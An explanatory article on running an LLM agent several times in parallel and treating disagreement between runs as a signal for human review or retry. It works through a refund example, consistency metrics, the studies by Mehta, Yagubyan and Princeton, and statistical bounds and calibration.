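# Disagreement between parallel agent runs as a trigger for human review or automatic retry

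## What does it mean to check an agent against copies of itself?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, using software tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Given the same task twice, the same agent often takes different steps and sometimes reaches a different answer. One possible check is to run the agent several times on the same task and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign that something may be wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, proposed sending the case to a person or having the system try again when the runs disagree in the first few steps.

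### Agents, runs and trajectories

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives the task and a description of the available tools, then writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a request to look up an order by its number. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it gives a final answer or takes a final action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used such a loop, limited to ten rounds, with simulated tools for calendars, email, contacts and similar office work. Mehta's agents answered factual questions with only three tools, which searched for document titles, fetched a document's text, and submitted the answer.

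A run is one complete pass through the loop, from the request to the final answer or action. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its steps, each with the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. Copies are runs of the same agent on the same task, started from the same state. They all use the same model and differ only in what it happened to generate each time.

Suppose a customer returns a lamp bought for 55 dollars and asks for the money back. The shop's agent has one tool that searches orders, one that opens the refund policy and one that proposes a payment. Three copies handle the request. Two of them search the order, read the policy, find that the shop deducts 15 dollars for return shipping, and propose 40 dollars. The third searches the order, skips the policy and proposes the full 55. The agreement score, the share of copies that give the most common final answer, is two thirds.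 The divergence point, the first step at which two copies take different actions, is step 2. (The tool has to stop at a proposal. Three copies with a live payment tool would send the customer 135 dollars.)

### Why identical requests give different runs

Most of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. A different draw may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change a tool call, which brings back a different result that every later step builds on. Yagubyan ran six models at temperature 1.0, the default at most providers, with simulated tools that always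 returned the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the model alone.

Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove differences between runs. Mehta tried this on 20 questions with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence of actions, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 distinct sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to how computers round numbers. A computer keeps only so many digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while subtracting the huge number before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order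 of the additions. Other users' traffic can therefore shift the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post on the company's tests, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests to one large model, all of them the same for the first 102 tokens.

Other writers attribute the effect to the graphics processors. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), for example, cites "hardware factors like GPU concurrency", meaning that parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' engineers reject that explanation for language models in use. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result each time, and they note that the computation behind a model's answer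 normally contains no step that depends on which part finishes first.

Many users can no longer control the temperature. The paper on formal specifications notes that GPT-5 does not let them set it, which seems to conflict with Mehta's GPT-5 results at three temperatures. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. When comparing copies, too little variation is as much of a problem as too much. Mehta's first Gemini runs produced identical action sequences more than 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second setting. A check built on that service would have found near-perfect agreement on every task, including the ones the agent got wrong.

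### The proposal and its four parts

The scheme comes from the discussion section of the February 2026 version of Mehta's preprint. A deployed system could run a task several times in parallel, check whether the runs agree, and treat early divergence as a reason for selective human review or automatic retry. Mehta offered this as a practical use for the study's measurements but did not test it. In the revised version, which a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML accepted, Mehta resampled existing runs to calculate how accurate an agent would be if it answered only when three finished runs agreed. That calculation covers withholding an answer at the end of a task, but not what happens when a person or a second attempt takes over after early divergence.

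The scheme has four parts: the copies, the comparison, the trigger, and the action. Evidence about one part is of little use in judging the others. For the copies, somebody has to choose how many to run, with what settings, and what their tools may do before the comparison. The comparison may cover final answers (40 dollars against 55) or steps (two copies open the policy where the third goes straight to the payment). The trigger is the rule that turns a measured difference into a decision, such as "fire unless all three amounts match" or "fire if any copy departs from the others within two steps". For the action, a member of staff might open the lamp case and settle the amount, or the system might discard all three runs and start again.

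Even when disagreement predicts mistakes well, the review or retry it triggers may not fix them. The clerk may approve whatever amount is at the top of the screen, and an agent that skips the policy in one run out of three may skip it again on a single retry. Studies that measure how well disagreement predicts errors therefore help evaluate the comparison and the trigger, but they cannot show that review or retry improves the outcome.

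A trigger that compares steps can fire earlier than one that compares answers. In the lamp case, it could fire as soon as the third copy skips the policy, before the other two have finished. An early alarm avoids running the remaining steps and, in tasks with irreversible actions, may come before the damage. But copies can also diverge harmlessly. If one copy opens the policy before the order and another opens the order first, they diverge at step 1 and both arrive at 40 dollars. How often early differences are harmless has to be measured. Mehta's revised figures are discouraging, since agreement at the second step predicts correctness barely better than chance.

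### Voting, best-of-N and older relatives

Two established techniques that also run a model several times on one task are easy to confuse with this scheme. Majority voting uses the copies to choose an answer. In the lamp case, the agent would pay 40 dollars and close the ticket, with no record of the dissenting answer. Best-of-N selection generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The score might come from a second model trained to recognise good solutions, or it might be the probability that the first model gave to its own output. A scoring method that favoured customer satisfaction could well pick the 55 dollars. Mehta's proposal instead uses the copies to decide whether the agent should settle the case at all. A designer can combine the methods, for instance by paying the majority amount whenever the trigger does not fire.

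The idea combines two that are older than today's agents. The first is to treat agreement between repeated attempts as a sign of confidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model reason through each question 40 times and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B model, this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of attempts agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested reading a low share as a sign of low confidence. Their method involved no tools or actions, and it required answers from a fixed set so that a program could count matches. The second idea is the reject option, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) decline a doubtful case. Chow (1970),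 in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for trading errors against rejections, which is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely category falls below a threshold that depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, objected that this is often hard to quantify, as with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and let the user set a tolerable error rate instead. On the ImageNet image collection, with five guesses allowed per picture, their method could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still answering for almost 60% of the test images. Mehta's revised version combines the two ideas by using the share of agreeing runs as the measure of confidence.

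### Counting right and wrong alarms

Imagine that the shop records 100 refund requests, runs three copies on each, and later has an expert establish the correct amount. The agent's answer is the amount that most copies propose, or the first copy's amount if all three differ. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Agreement among the three copies | Agent's answer right | Agent's answer wrong |
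|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 64 | 6 |
| Two agree | 14 | 10 |
| None agree | 2 | 4 |

Without any check, the agent is wrong on 20 requests. A trigger that fires whenever the copies are not unanimous fires on 30 requests, and the agent is wrong on 14 of them. The other 16 are false alarms, because the agent would have got them right. The lamp is one of these if the policy does deduct 15 dollars, since the majority's answer of 40 dollars was then correct and a clerk spent time confirming it. If the shop had waived the deduction that week, 40 dollars would have been wrong and the alarm would have been justified.

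The six wrong answers in the top row are missed errors, meaning the trigger did not flag them. They are also consistent errors, because the copies agreed on each one. For example, all three copies might have read an outdated policy page and proposed the same wrong amount.

Geifman and El-Yaniv define coverage as the share of cases that a system answers rather than declines. Here it is 70%, the share of tasks completed without being sent to review. They call the error rate on the answered cases selective risk, which is the share of all cases that the system answers and gets wrong, divided by coverage. For the shop, that is 0.06 divided by 0.70, or about 8.6%, compared with 20% with no check. A more lenient trigger, which fires only when all three copies differ, raises coverage to 94% and cuts false alarms to two, but it lets 16 wrong refunds through and raises the error rate on answered cases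 to 17%.

Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge the signal independently of any one threshold. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the shop's 20 failures with each of its 80 successes gives 1,600 pairs. The failed request has the lower agreement score in 952 pairs, and the two scores are equal in 532, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is (952 + 266) / 1,600, or about 0.76. Ties are common because three copies can produce only three different scores.

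The AUROC alone does not determine how many alarms will be false, since that also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose a better agent is wrong on only 5% of requests, but its copies disagree as often as before on both failures and successes. The AUROC stays at 0.76. Out of 1,000 requests, the stricter trigger now catches 35 of the 50 errors and raises 190 false alarms, so the agent was right in about five of every six cases sent to the clerk.

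## How is disagreement between runs measured?

A program that monitors thousands of runs needs a formula to measure how much they disagree. Some formulas compare the runs' final answers, while others compare the tool calls that led to those answers or the number of steps. The choice matters because the same three runs can agree completely under one measure and differ widely under another.

### Final answers

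The agreement score, 2/3 in the lamp case, takes the least work. Mehta writes it as

s = (number of runs that gave the most common answer) / k

where k is the number of copies.

The score ignores how the remaining copies spread out. Suppose that ten copies split six to four between 40 and 55 dollars, and that on another request six copies propose 40 dollars while the other four each name a different amount. The agreement score is 0.6 both times, although the second agent seems far less sure of the alternative. Answer entropy separates the two cases. If p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer, then

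H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the distinct answers. It is zero when every copy agrees and rises as the answers scatter: 0.97 bits for the six-to-four split and 1.77 bits for the other. For the lamp, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, it is 0.92 bits. With only three copies, though, entropy adds nothing to the agreement score, since the two measures rank the three possible splits in the same order.

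Distinct answers are harder to count when they are sentences than when they are dollar amounts. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" in one run and "It's Paris" in the next, and a program that compares characters would count two answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before computing the entropy, an idea three of the four researchers had introduced in 2023. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true unless the other is. A language model or a smaller program trained for the purpose judges the entailment.

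In the standard version of semantic entropy, a group's p is the total probability that the model gave to the sampled answers in that group, divided by the total for all the sampled answers. Many companies do not disclose these probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also offer a discrete version, in which p is the fraction of sampled answers that fall in the group. The discrete version performed about as well in their tests. In the lamp example, it again gives 0.92 bits, regardless of how the copies phrase the two amounts.

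Reports and other long answers take more work to compare because two reports can both be accurate but cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy across each claim's questions.

### Actions and effort

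The crudest measure of what the copies did is the number of distinct action sequences, which is two in the lamp case. Yagubyan counted distinct sequences of tool names over ten runs per task and found an average of 1.6 for GPT-4.1 and 3.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. One skipped step raises this count as much as a completely different approach does.

Mehta and Yagubyan compute the divergence point (step 2 in the lamp case) differently. Mehta takes the earliest step at which any runs differ, while Yagubyan takes the average step at which a pair of runs first differs. Mehta's measure depends on the number of runs, because adding a run can make the divergence point earlier but never later.

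Yagubyan's tool sequence similarity measures how far apart the sequences are. It uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of tool names into another. For each pair of runs,

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer sequence)

and the final score is the average over all pairs. The first two copies in the lamp case used identical sequences, so their similarity is 1. Deleting the policy step turns either of them into the third, which makes one edit in a sequence of three and a similarity of 2/3. The average is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.78.

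Comparing tool names misses differences in what the agent typed into the tools. Yagubyan's argument consistency lines up two runs step by step and compares the inputs at each step as pairs of a field and its value, such as "amount: 40". The score for a step is the number of pairs the two runs share, divided by the number of distinct pairs in either. The final figure averages these scores over every step that two runs both reached. Suppose the order search takes an order number, the policy tool takes a page name, and the payment tool takes an order number and an amount. All three copies match at step 1. At step 2, the first two look up the same policy page while the third uses the payment tool, so the third shares no pairs with either. Only the first two reach step 3, and they match there too. That makes five matches in seven comparisons, or 0.71. The formula never compares the 40-dollar payment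 with the 55-dollar one, because they happen at different steps.

Differences in effort are easier to measure, because nobody has to decide whether two texts are the same. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation of the step counts by their mean. For the lamp, the counts are 3, 3 and 2, with a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which gives 0.18. Mehta also reports a cruder figure, the difference in steps between the longest and shortest runs divided by the steps in the longest, which is 0.33 here. The two measures are not interchangeable, since for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Mehta's factual questions, the coefficient of variation was 8.2% and the cruder figure was 22.2%.

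Two variants of the lamp case show what each measure detects. In one, the third copy follows the same steps as the others, including opening the policy, but proposes 55 dollars. In the other, it opens the policy before searching the order and proposes 40 dollars like the rest.

| Measure | Third copy skips the policy, proposes 55 | Same steps, proposes 55 | Steps in another order, proposes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
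| Agreement score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Answer entropy (bits) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Distinct tool sequences | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Divergence point | step 2 | step 3 | step 1 |
| Tool sequence similarity | 0.78 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Argument consistency | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Variation in step count | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The harmless reordering gets the worst similarity score in the table, and the refund with the wrong amount gets a perfect one. The example is artificial, and in Yagubyan's data tool sequence similarity did track task success, while argument consistency did not. But comparing tool names can't be relied on to catch wrong amounts.

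### The Princeton consistency scores

The measures so far describe one task at a time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) grades whole agents. The Princeton group ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one of general research questions and one of simulated customer service. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Their consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally.

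Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, and is

(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If 40 dollars is the right refund for the lamp, p is 2/3 and the score is 0.11. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five. If approval is correct, that agent scores only 0.04.

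The squared formula replaced the preprint's faulty one, which divided the variance of the five results by p(1 − p) and subtracted the ratio from 1. That variance used the usual small-sample correction, which divides by K − 1 instead of the number of runs, K. For pass-or-fail results, this makes the ratio K/(K − 1) whenever the runs are not unanimous, so any five runs that disagreed scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same zero as one that succeeded three times. Their corrected scores are 0.36 and 0.04. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four outside readers noticed the mistake independently.

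A live system cannot use outcome consistency as a trigger, because someone has to grade the runs first. Agents that fail consistently also get high scores. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that succeeds about half the time has 0.55. The formula does not compare wrong answers with one another, so five failed runs that propose five different refunds score a perfect 1, while their agreement score would be 0.2.

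Trajectory consistency is the average of two figures. One is based on the order of actions and uses the same edit-distance formula as Yagubyan's. The other ignores order and compares how often each run used each type of action. If P and Q are the action frequencies of two runs and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when two runs use the same mix of actions and 1 when they have no action in common. The consistency figure is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs. In the lamp case, the first two copies use each tool for a third of their actions, and the third copy splits its actions evenly between searching and the payment. The third copy's divergence from each of the others is 0.19, which gives a consistency figure of 0.87. The first two copies alone would score 1, because they differ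 only in the order of their first two steps. Real agents also score higher when order does not count. Princeton's scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the sequence.

Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page with longer definitions, compares trajectories only among successful runs because failed ones may vary for unrelated reasons. This restriction is sensible for a benchmark but useless for a trigger, because it can hide the disagreement that the trigger should detect. If 55 dollars is wrong, the third copy is excluded from the lamp comparison and the remaining two are perfectly consistent.

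Resource consistency is e raised to the power of minus the average coefficient of variation across kinds of resource, such as cost, time and number of model calls. The lamp scores 0.84 on step counts alone. The paper illustrates a poor score with an agent that uses 1,000 tokens in one run and 50,000 in another for the same request.

### When do two different texts count as the same?

Comparing answers or arguments requires a rule for when two of them count as equivalent. One copy of the refund agent may search for "lamp return policy" and another for "refund rules for lamps", and both may find the same page. Two coding agents may fix a bug with different code that behaves the same way. An overly strict rule raises false alarms by treating such pairs as disagreements, but loosening it too much hides real disagreement.

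Exact matching is the strictest rule. In Yagubyan's experiment, fewer than 5% of final responses matched word for word, even when the runs had made the same tool calls, so a trigger using this rule would send almost everything to a person. Exact matching also distorts grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 43.6% of Mehta's questions right under exact matching, and 81.5% when one text only had to contain the other, regardless of capitalization.

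Normalisation removes differences that should not matter before outputs are compared, for example by putting everything in lower case or writing all dates the same way. Yagubyan gives the example of "Alice" and "alice", which find the same person in an address book that ignores capitals. On a Linux server, they name two different files, so the right normalisation depends on the tool. Mehta's containment rule can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. It marked "Kelly Osbourne" wrong because the reference answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne", and it would accept "40 dollars" as a match for "140 dollars".

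A model acting as judge can recognise paraphrases that no list of rules would cover, but its mistakes are harder to foresee. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers said that a television service launched in 1998 and others that it launched on 1 October 1998. The two-way test put them in separate groups and flagged a probable error, because the full date implies the year but the year does not imply the full date. Requiring entailment in only one direction would fix this case. It would also group "the customer gets a refund of 55 dollars" with "the customer gets a refund of 40 dollars" if a third answer said only "the customer gets a refund", because both imply the third. Judging also costs money, since checking every pair among ten answers in both directions takes 90 judgements.

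If a computer can run the outputs, a program can compare their behaviour. It might run two patches on the same inputs, or treat two search queries as equal if they return the same documents. This only compares behaviour on the inputs somebody thought to try. Suppose one patch to the shop's software always subtracts 15 dollars for shipping from a refund, and another does the same but never lets the refund fall below zero. They give identical refunds on orders of 55 and 80 dollars, but on a 10-dollar order the first gives minus 5 dollars and the second gives zero. False differences also occur, for instance when a program prints the current time. Payments and other actions with consequences need to be run in a simulated environment.

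### How little a few copies establish

Even with a perfect rule for equivalence, three runs are a very small sample. If an agent proposes $40 in 70% of its runs and $55 in the other 30%, three runs will agree 37% of the time, and in some of those cases all three will propose $55.

Mehta's revised paper gives a bound on this kind of error. Let s* be the true probability of the agent's most common answer, the share it would reach over an unlimited number of runs. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent trials, Mehta states that with probability at least 1 − δ the observed agreement score lies within

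√( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

of s*. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) this margin is 0.78 for 3 copies, 0.43 for 10 and 0.30 for 20. Three unanimous copies therefore show only that s* is at least 0.22, which Mehta concedes is useless. Getting the margin down to 0.1 would take 185 copies.

The proof does not quite support the claim, because it applies the inequality to an answer fixed in advance. On average, the share of copies giving a fixed answer equals that answer's true probability. The agreement score instead uses the share of whichever answer was most common in those same runs, which biases the score upward. For example, suppose an agent proposes 40 dollars half the time and 55 dollars the other half. At least two of any three copies must match, so the agreement score is always 2/3 or 1. It averages 0.75, while s* is 0.5.

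The proof still shows that the score is unlikely to fall far below s*, because the winning answer has at least as many votes as any answer fixed in advance. But a designer needs to know that a high score means a high s*, and that requires the inequality to hold for every possible answer at once. With only two possible answers, it does so automatically, because one gains exactly what the other loses. With m possible answers, the usual correction replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2m/δ). For five possible refunds, the margins grow to 0.94 for 3 copies, 0.51 for 10 and 0.36 for 20. For free text, m is unknown. The proof as printed does not establish Mehta's original margins, though they may well hold anyway, since Hoeffding's inequality tends to give wider margins than necessary.

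When all copies agree, an exact calculation gives a tighter lower bound on the answer's probability than Hoeffding's inequality does. If an answer chosen in advance has probability p, all k copies give it with probability pᵏ. For ten copies, this is below 5% unless p is at least 0.74, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.57. For three copies, the exact threshold is 0.37, which is still less than half.

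These calculations all assume that the runs are independent. Mehta's tools only read from a fixed collection of documents, so one run could not affect the next. A refund agent that leaves a note on the order would break the assumption, because later runs would read the note and might follow it.

Entropy has its own small-sample problem, which is that the copies may not have produced every answer the agent is capable of giving. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete semantic entropy from small samples with a reference value computed from 100 answers. The small samples gave values that were too low on average, including at the customary ten answers. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n copies give d distinct answers, and f of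 those answers appear only once, a standard estimate of the total number of possible answers is

d × n / (n − f)

For the lamp this is 2 × 3 / (3 − 1) = 3, which suggests one more amount that no copy has proposed yet. Adjusting the entropy formula in the same way raises the entropy from 0.92 to 1.54 bits. The estimate divides by zero when all the answers differ, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second one based on how strongly the answers entail each other. On a set of biomedical questions answered by a small Mistral model, their version cut the mean squared error of the entropy from 2.04 to 0.73. The correction does little for a trigger in the case that matters most, when all three copies propose the same amount. No answer then appears only once, so the estimated number of possible answers is 1 and the corrected entropy is still zero.

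## Does disagreement between finished runs predict errors?

Disagreement between finished runs predicts errors moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 in most published tests. No single measure of disagreement works best everywhere. Disagreement between final answers predicts errors for some models, while disagreement between steps does so for others.

### Mehta's 8,000 runs

Mehta took 200 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers combine facts from more than one passage. Each question came with two paragraphs that held the necessary facts and eight distractors. Four models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta grouped the questions by how many distinct action sequences the ten runs produced.

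| Model | Correct with at most 2 sequences | Correct with 4 or more | Questions in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 122 and 66 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 141 and 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 155 and 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 61 and 104 |

These gaps are large, but even in the inconsistent group three of the four models were right more than half the time. An alarm based on disagreement will therefore raise many false alarms. Mehta used disagreement to predict whether the majority answer was wrong, and reported the best-performing measure for each model. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real error, and recall is the share of errors that set off an alarm. The counts below follow from Mehta's percentages.

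| Model | Alarm fires when | Alarms | Errors caught | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | more than 4 sequences | 43 | 31 of 57 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | answer entropy above 1.5 | 49 | 22 of 44 | 44.9% | 50.0% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 | answer entropy above 1.5 | 62 | 22 of 39 | 35.5% | 56.4% | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | answer entropy above 0.5 | 88 | 21 of 33 | 23.9% | 63.6% | 0.619 |

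Claude's alarm was triggered when at least two of the ten runs differed from the most common answer. This happened on 88 of the 200 questions, and the majority was right on 67 of those. The alarm's precision was therefore 23.9%, a small improvement over the 16.5% expected from picking questions at random, and it requires ten runs per question. Gemini's alarm is much better, with a precision of 72.1% against 28.5% for random picks. All of these figures are probably a little optimistic, because Mehta selected the best measure for each model on the same questions used to score it.

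Agreement also depends on the type of question. Among the first 100 questions, Llama was right on 80.0% of the yes-or-no questions comparing two things and 75.7% of the others, but its average agreement was lower on the comparisons (62.4% against 76.6%). A single threshold would flag a larger share of the comparisons even though Llama did slightly better on them, but the sample included only 21 comparisons.

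Mehta also ran the four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Ranking the models by how much their step counts varied gave the same order as before. But Mehta had success rates for only ten of the tasks, so this experiment does not show whether disagreement predicts failure in programming.

### Does disagreement only reveal hard questions?

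Hard questions cause both errors and disagreement, so difficulty alone could produce the gap. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average accuracy and compared consistent and inconsistent questions of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easiest questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama, 6.8 for GPT-5 and −0.5 for Claude. All four gaps were positive among the 32 medium questions, but some groups contained as few as six questions.

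On the 36 hardest questions, the gap reversed for every model except GPT-5, with accuracy 4 to 6 points lower on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones. Mehta's containment rule had marked some correct answers wrong over small differences in wording. When Mehta instead scored answers by how many words they shared with the reference, the reversal disappeared, and accuracy was 9 to 16 points higher on consistent questions for all four models.

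Mehta also computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of a third. With difficulty controlled for, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta concludes that the effect survives controls for difficulty. The evidence is convincing for Gemini, but the p-values for GPT-5 and Llama, 0.025 and 0.028, would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four models at once. Mehta attributes the lack of an effect for Claude to a ceiling, since Claude was consistently right on 68% of the questions, which left little variation to predict. Controlling for difficulty this way can also hide part of a real effect, because a quarter of each difficulty estimate comes from the model under test.

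For a trigger, it matters less why disagreement predicts errors, since a shop would want to flag a difficult refund even if disagreement only reflected the difficulty. The controls matter more for deciding whether to run copies at all, because another sign of difficulty might work as well without them. The length of a single run is one candidate. In Mehta's data, questions that took more steps on average also produced more distinct sequences, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74.

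### Voting on an answer or withholding it

Mehta used the same runs to compare majority voting among three copies with a unanimity rule, which answers only when all three agree. The last column of the table gives the majority answer's accuracy on the questions that the unanimity rule leaves unanswered, which can be calculated from the other columns.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | When all three agree | Coverage | Majority answer on withheld questions |
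|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | about 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | about 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | about 70% |

Voting gained at most 2 points, while requiring unanimity gained 6 to 14 points for three of the models. Both can be true of the same runs. Suppose that an agent faces 100 tasks with two possible answers each. It always gets 60 right, always gets 10 wrong, and guesses on the other 30. A single run is right on 75 tasks on average. The majority of three guesses is right half the time, so voting also averages 75. If all three runs must agree, the agent answers the 70 tasks on which its answer never changes and about a quarter of the 30 guesses. It is right on 82% of the tasks it answers because the rule removes most of the guesses,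 though it keeps the 10 tasks the agent always gets wrong.

Mehta attributes the weak result of voting to agents repeating their errors. If an agent searches for the wrong person at the second step, every later step builds on that search, and several copies may make the same mistake. Mehta contrasts the weak result with the gains of 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues obtained by voting on answers to single questions. Some of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since Wang and colleagues used 40. With ten runs instead of three, Mehta's gain from voting rose to 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, but it stayed below 1 for GPT-5 and became slightly negative for Gemini.

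The accuracy figures for the two methods also cover different sets of questions. With Claude, voting gives about 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones per 100 questions. The unanimity rule gives 54 right and 8 wrong, and leaves 38 unanswered. Whether the unanimity rule is an improvement depends on how those 38 are handled.

Gemini had the best AUROC of the four models, yet requiring all five runs to agree raised its accuracy by only about 1 point, to 74.3%. Mehta attributes this to Gemini having many consistent errors relative to the questions on which it wavers but sometimes succeeds. Yet by Mehta's own count, which is based on action sequences, Gemini had no more consistent errors than GPT-5. A simpler reading is that the AUROC of 0.775 comes from counting action sequences, while the unanimity rule uses only final answers. Gemini's action sequences seem to have been informative, while agreement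 on its final answers was not. Copying the rule from Claude to Gemini would have meant withholding a third of the answers for almost no benefit.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

In Mehta's data, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 9 percentage points for Llama and 15 to 17 for the other models, so an agreement score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. To promise a particular error rate, a designer has to set the threshold using tasks with known answers. Split-conformal calibration does this with a mathematical guarantee.

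Of the shop's 20 wrong refunds, four had an agreement score of 1/3, ten had 2/3, and six had 1. If the next failure comes from the same source as these 20 and we rank all 21 by agreement, the new one is equally likely to land in any position. The chance that it scores no higher than the 14th-lowest of the old ones is therefore at least 14/21. The 14th-lowest score is 2/3, so a trigger that fires unless all three copies agree will catch the next failure with a probability of at least two thirds. The shop cannot get a useful guarantee of 90% this way, because it would have to use the 19th-lowest score as the threshold. That score is 1, so the trigger would fire on every request.

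Besides the agreement scores, the guarantee requires someone to establish the right answers for the calibration tasks. Those tasks and the future ones must also be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. A new refund policy or an updated model breaks this condition. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over all tasks and possible calibration sets, so the trigger could catch nearly every wrong refund for clothing and miss most of those for lamps.

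Mehta compared the agreement rule with a conformal one on 100 questions per model. The conformal version set the agreement threshold on 70% of the questions and applied it to the other 30%, over 500 random splits. The trade-off between coverage and accuracy was nearly the same as when Mehta just required more runs to agree. Mehta takes this as evidence that agreement works without a calibration set, but similar results are expected because both methods select questions by how far the runs agree. The calibration set is for estimating how accurate a given threshold will be. Requiring three runs to agree gave 88% accuracy for Claude and 73% for Gemini, and nobody could have known which to expect without checking answers.

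### Yagubyan's office tasks

Yagubyan tested agents on office work instead of factual questions. The benchmark had 19 tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and emailing her that a meeting had moved. Six models completed each task ten times, and 77.1% of the 1,140 runs were correct. Yagubyan measured how similar the tool sequences were across runs for each combination of model and task, then split the combinations at a similarity score of 0.90. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time in the combinations above that score and 61.2% of the time in those below it. The correlation between argument consistency and correctness was 0.12, which was not significant.

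Part of the first result follows from the grading. To count as correct, a run had to call every tool on a list for that task, enter arguments that matched certain patterns, and give a response with the expected content. A run that skips a required tool therefore fails, and the omission also lowers the similarity score if the other runs call that tool. In the lamp case, a copy that skipped the refund policy would fail under this rubric even if it guessed the right amount.

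The rubric also makes the result for arguments less surprising. In the task about the moved meeting, the email only had to go to the right address and mention 3pm. Two runs that worded the email differently would lower argument consistency without affecting the grade. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That is reasonable for wording, but it would be risky to extend the conclusion to refund amounts.

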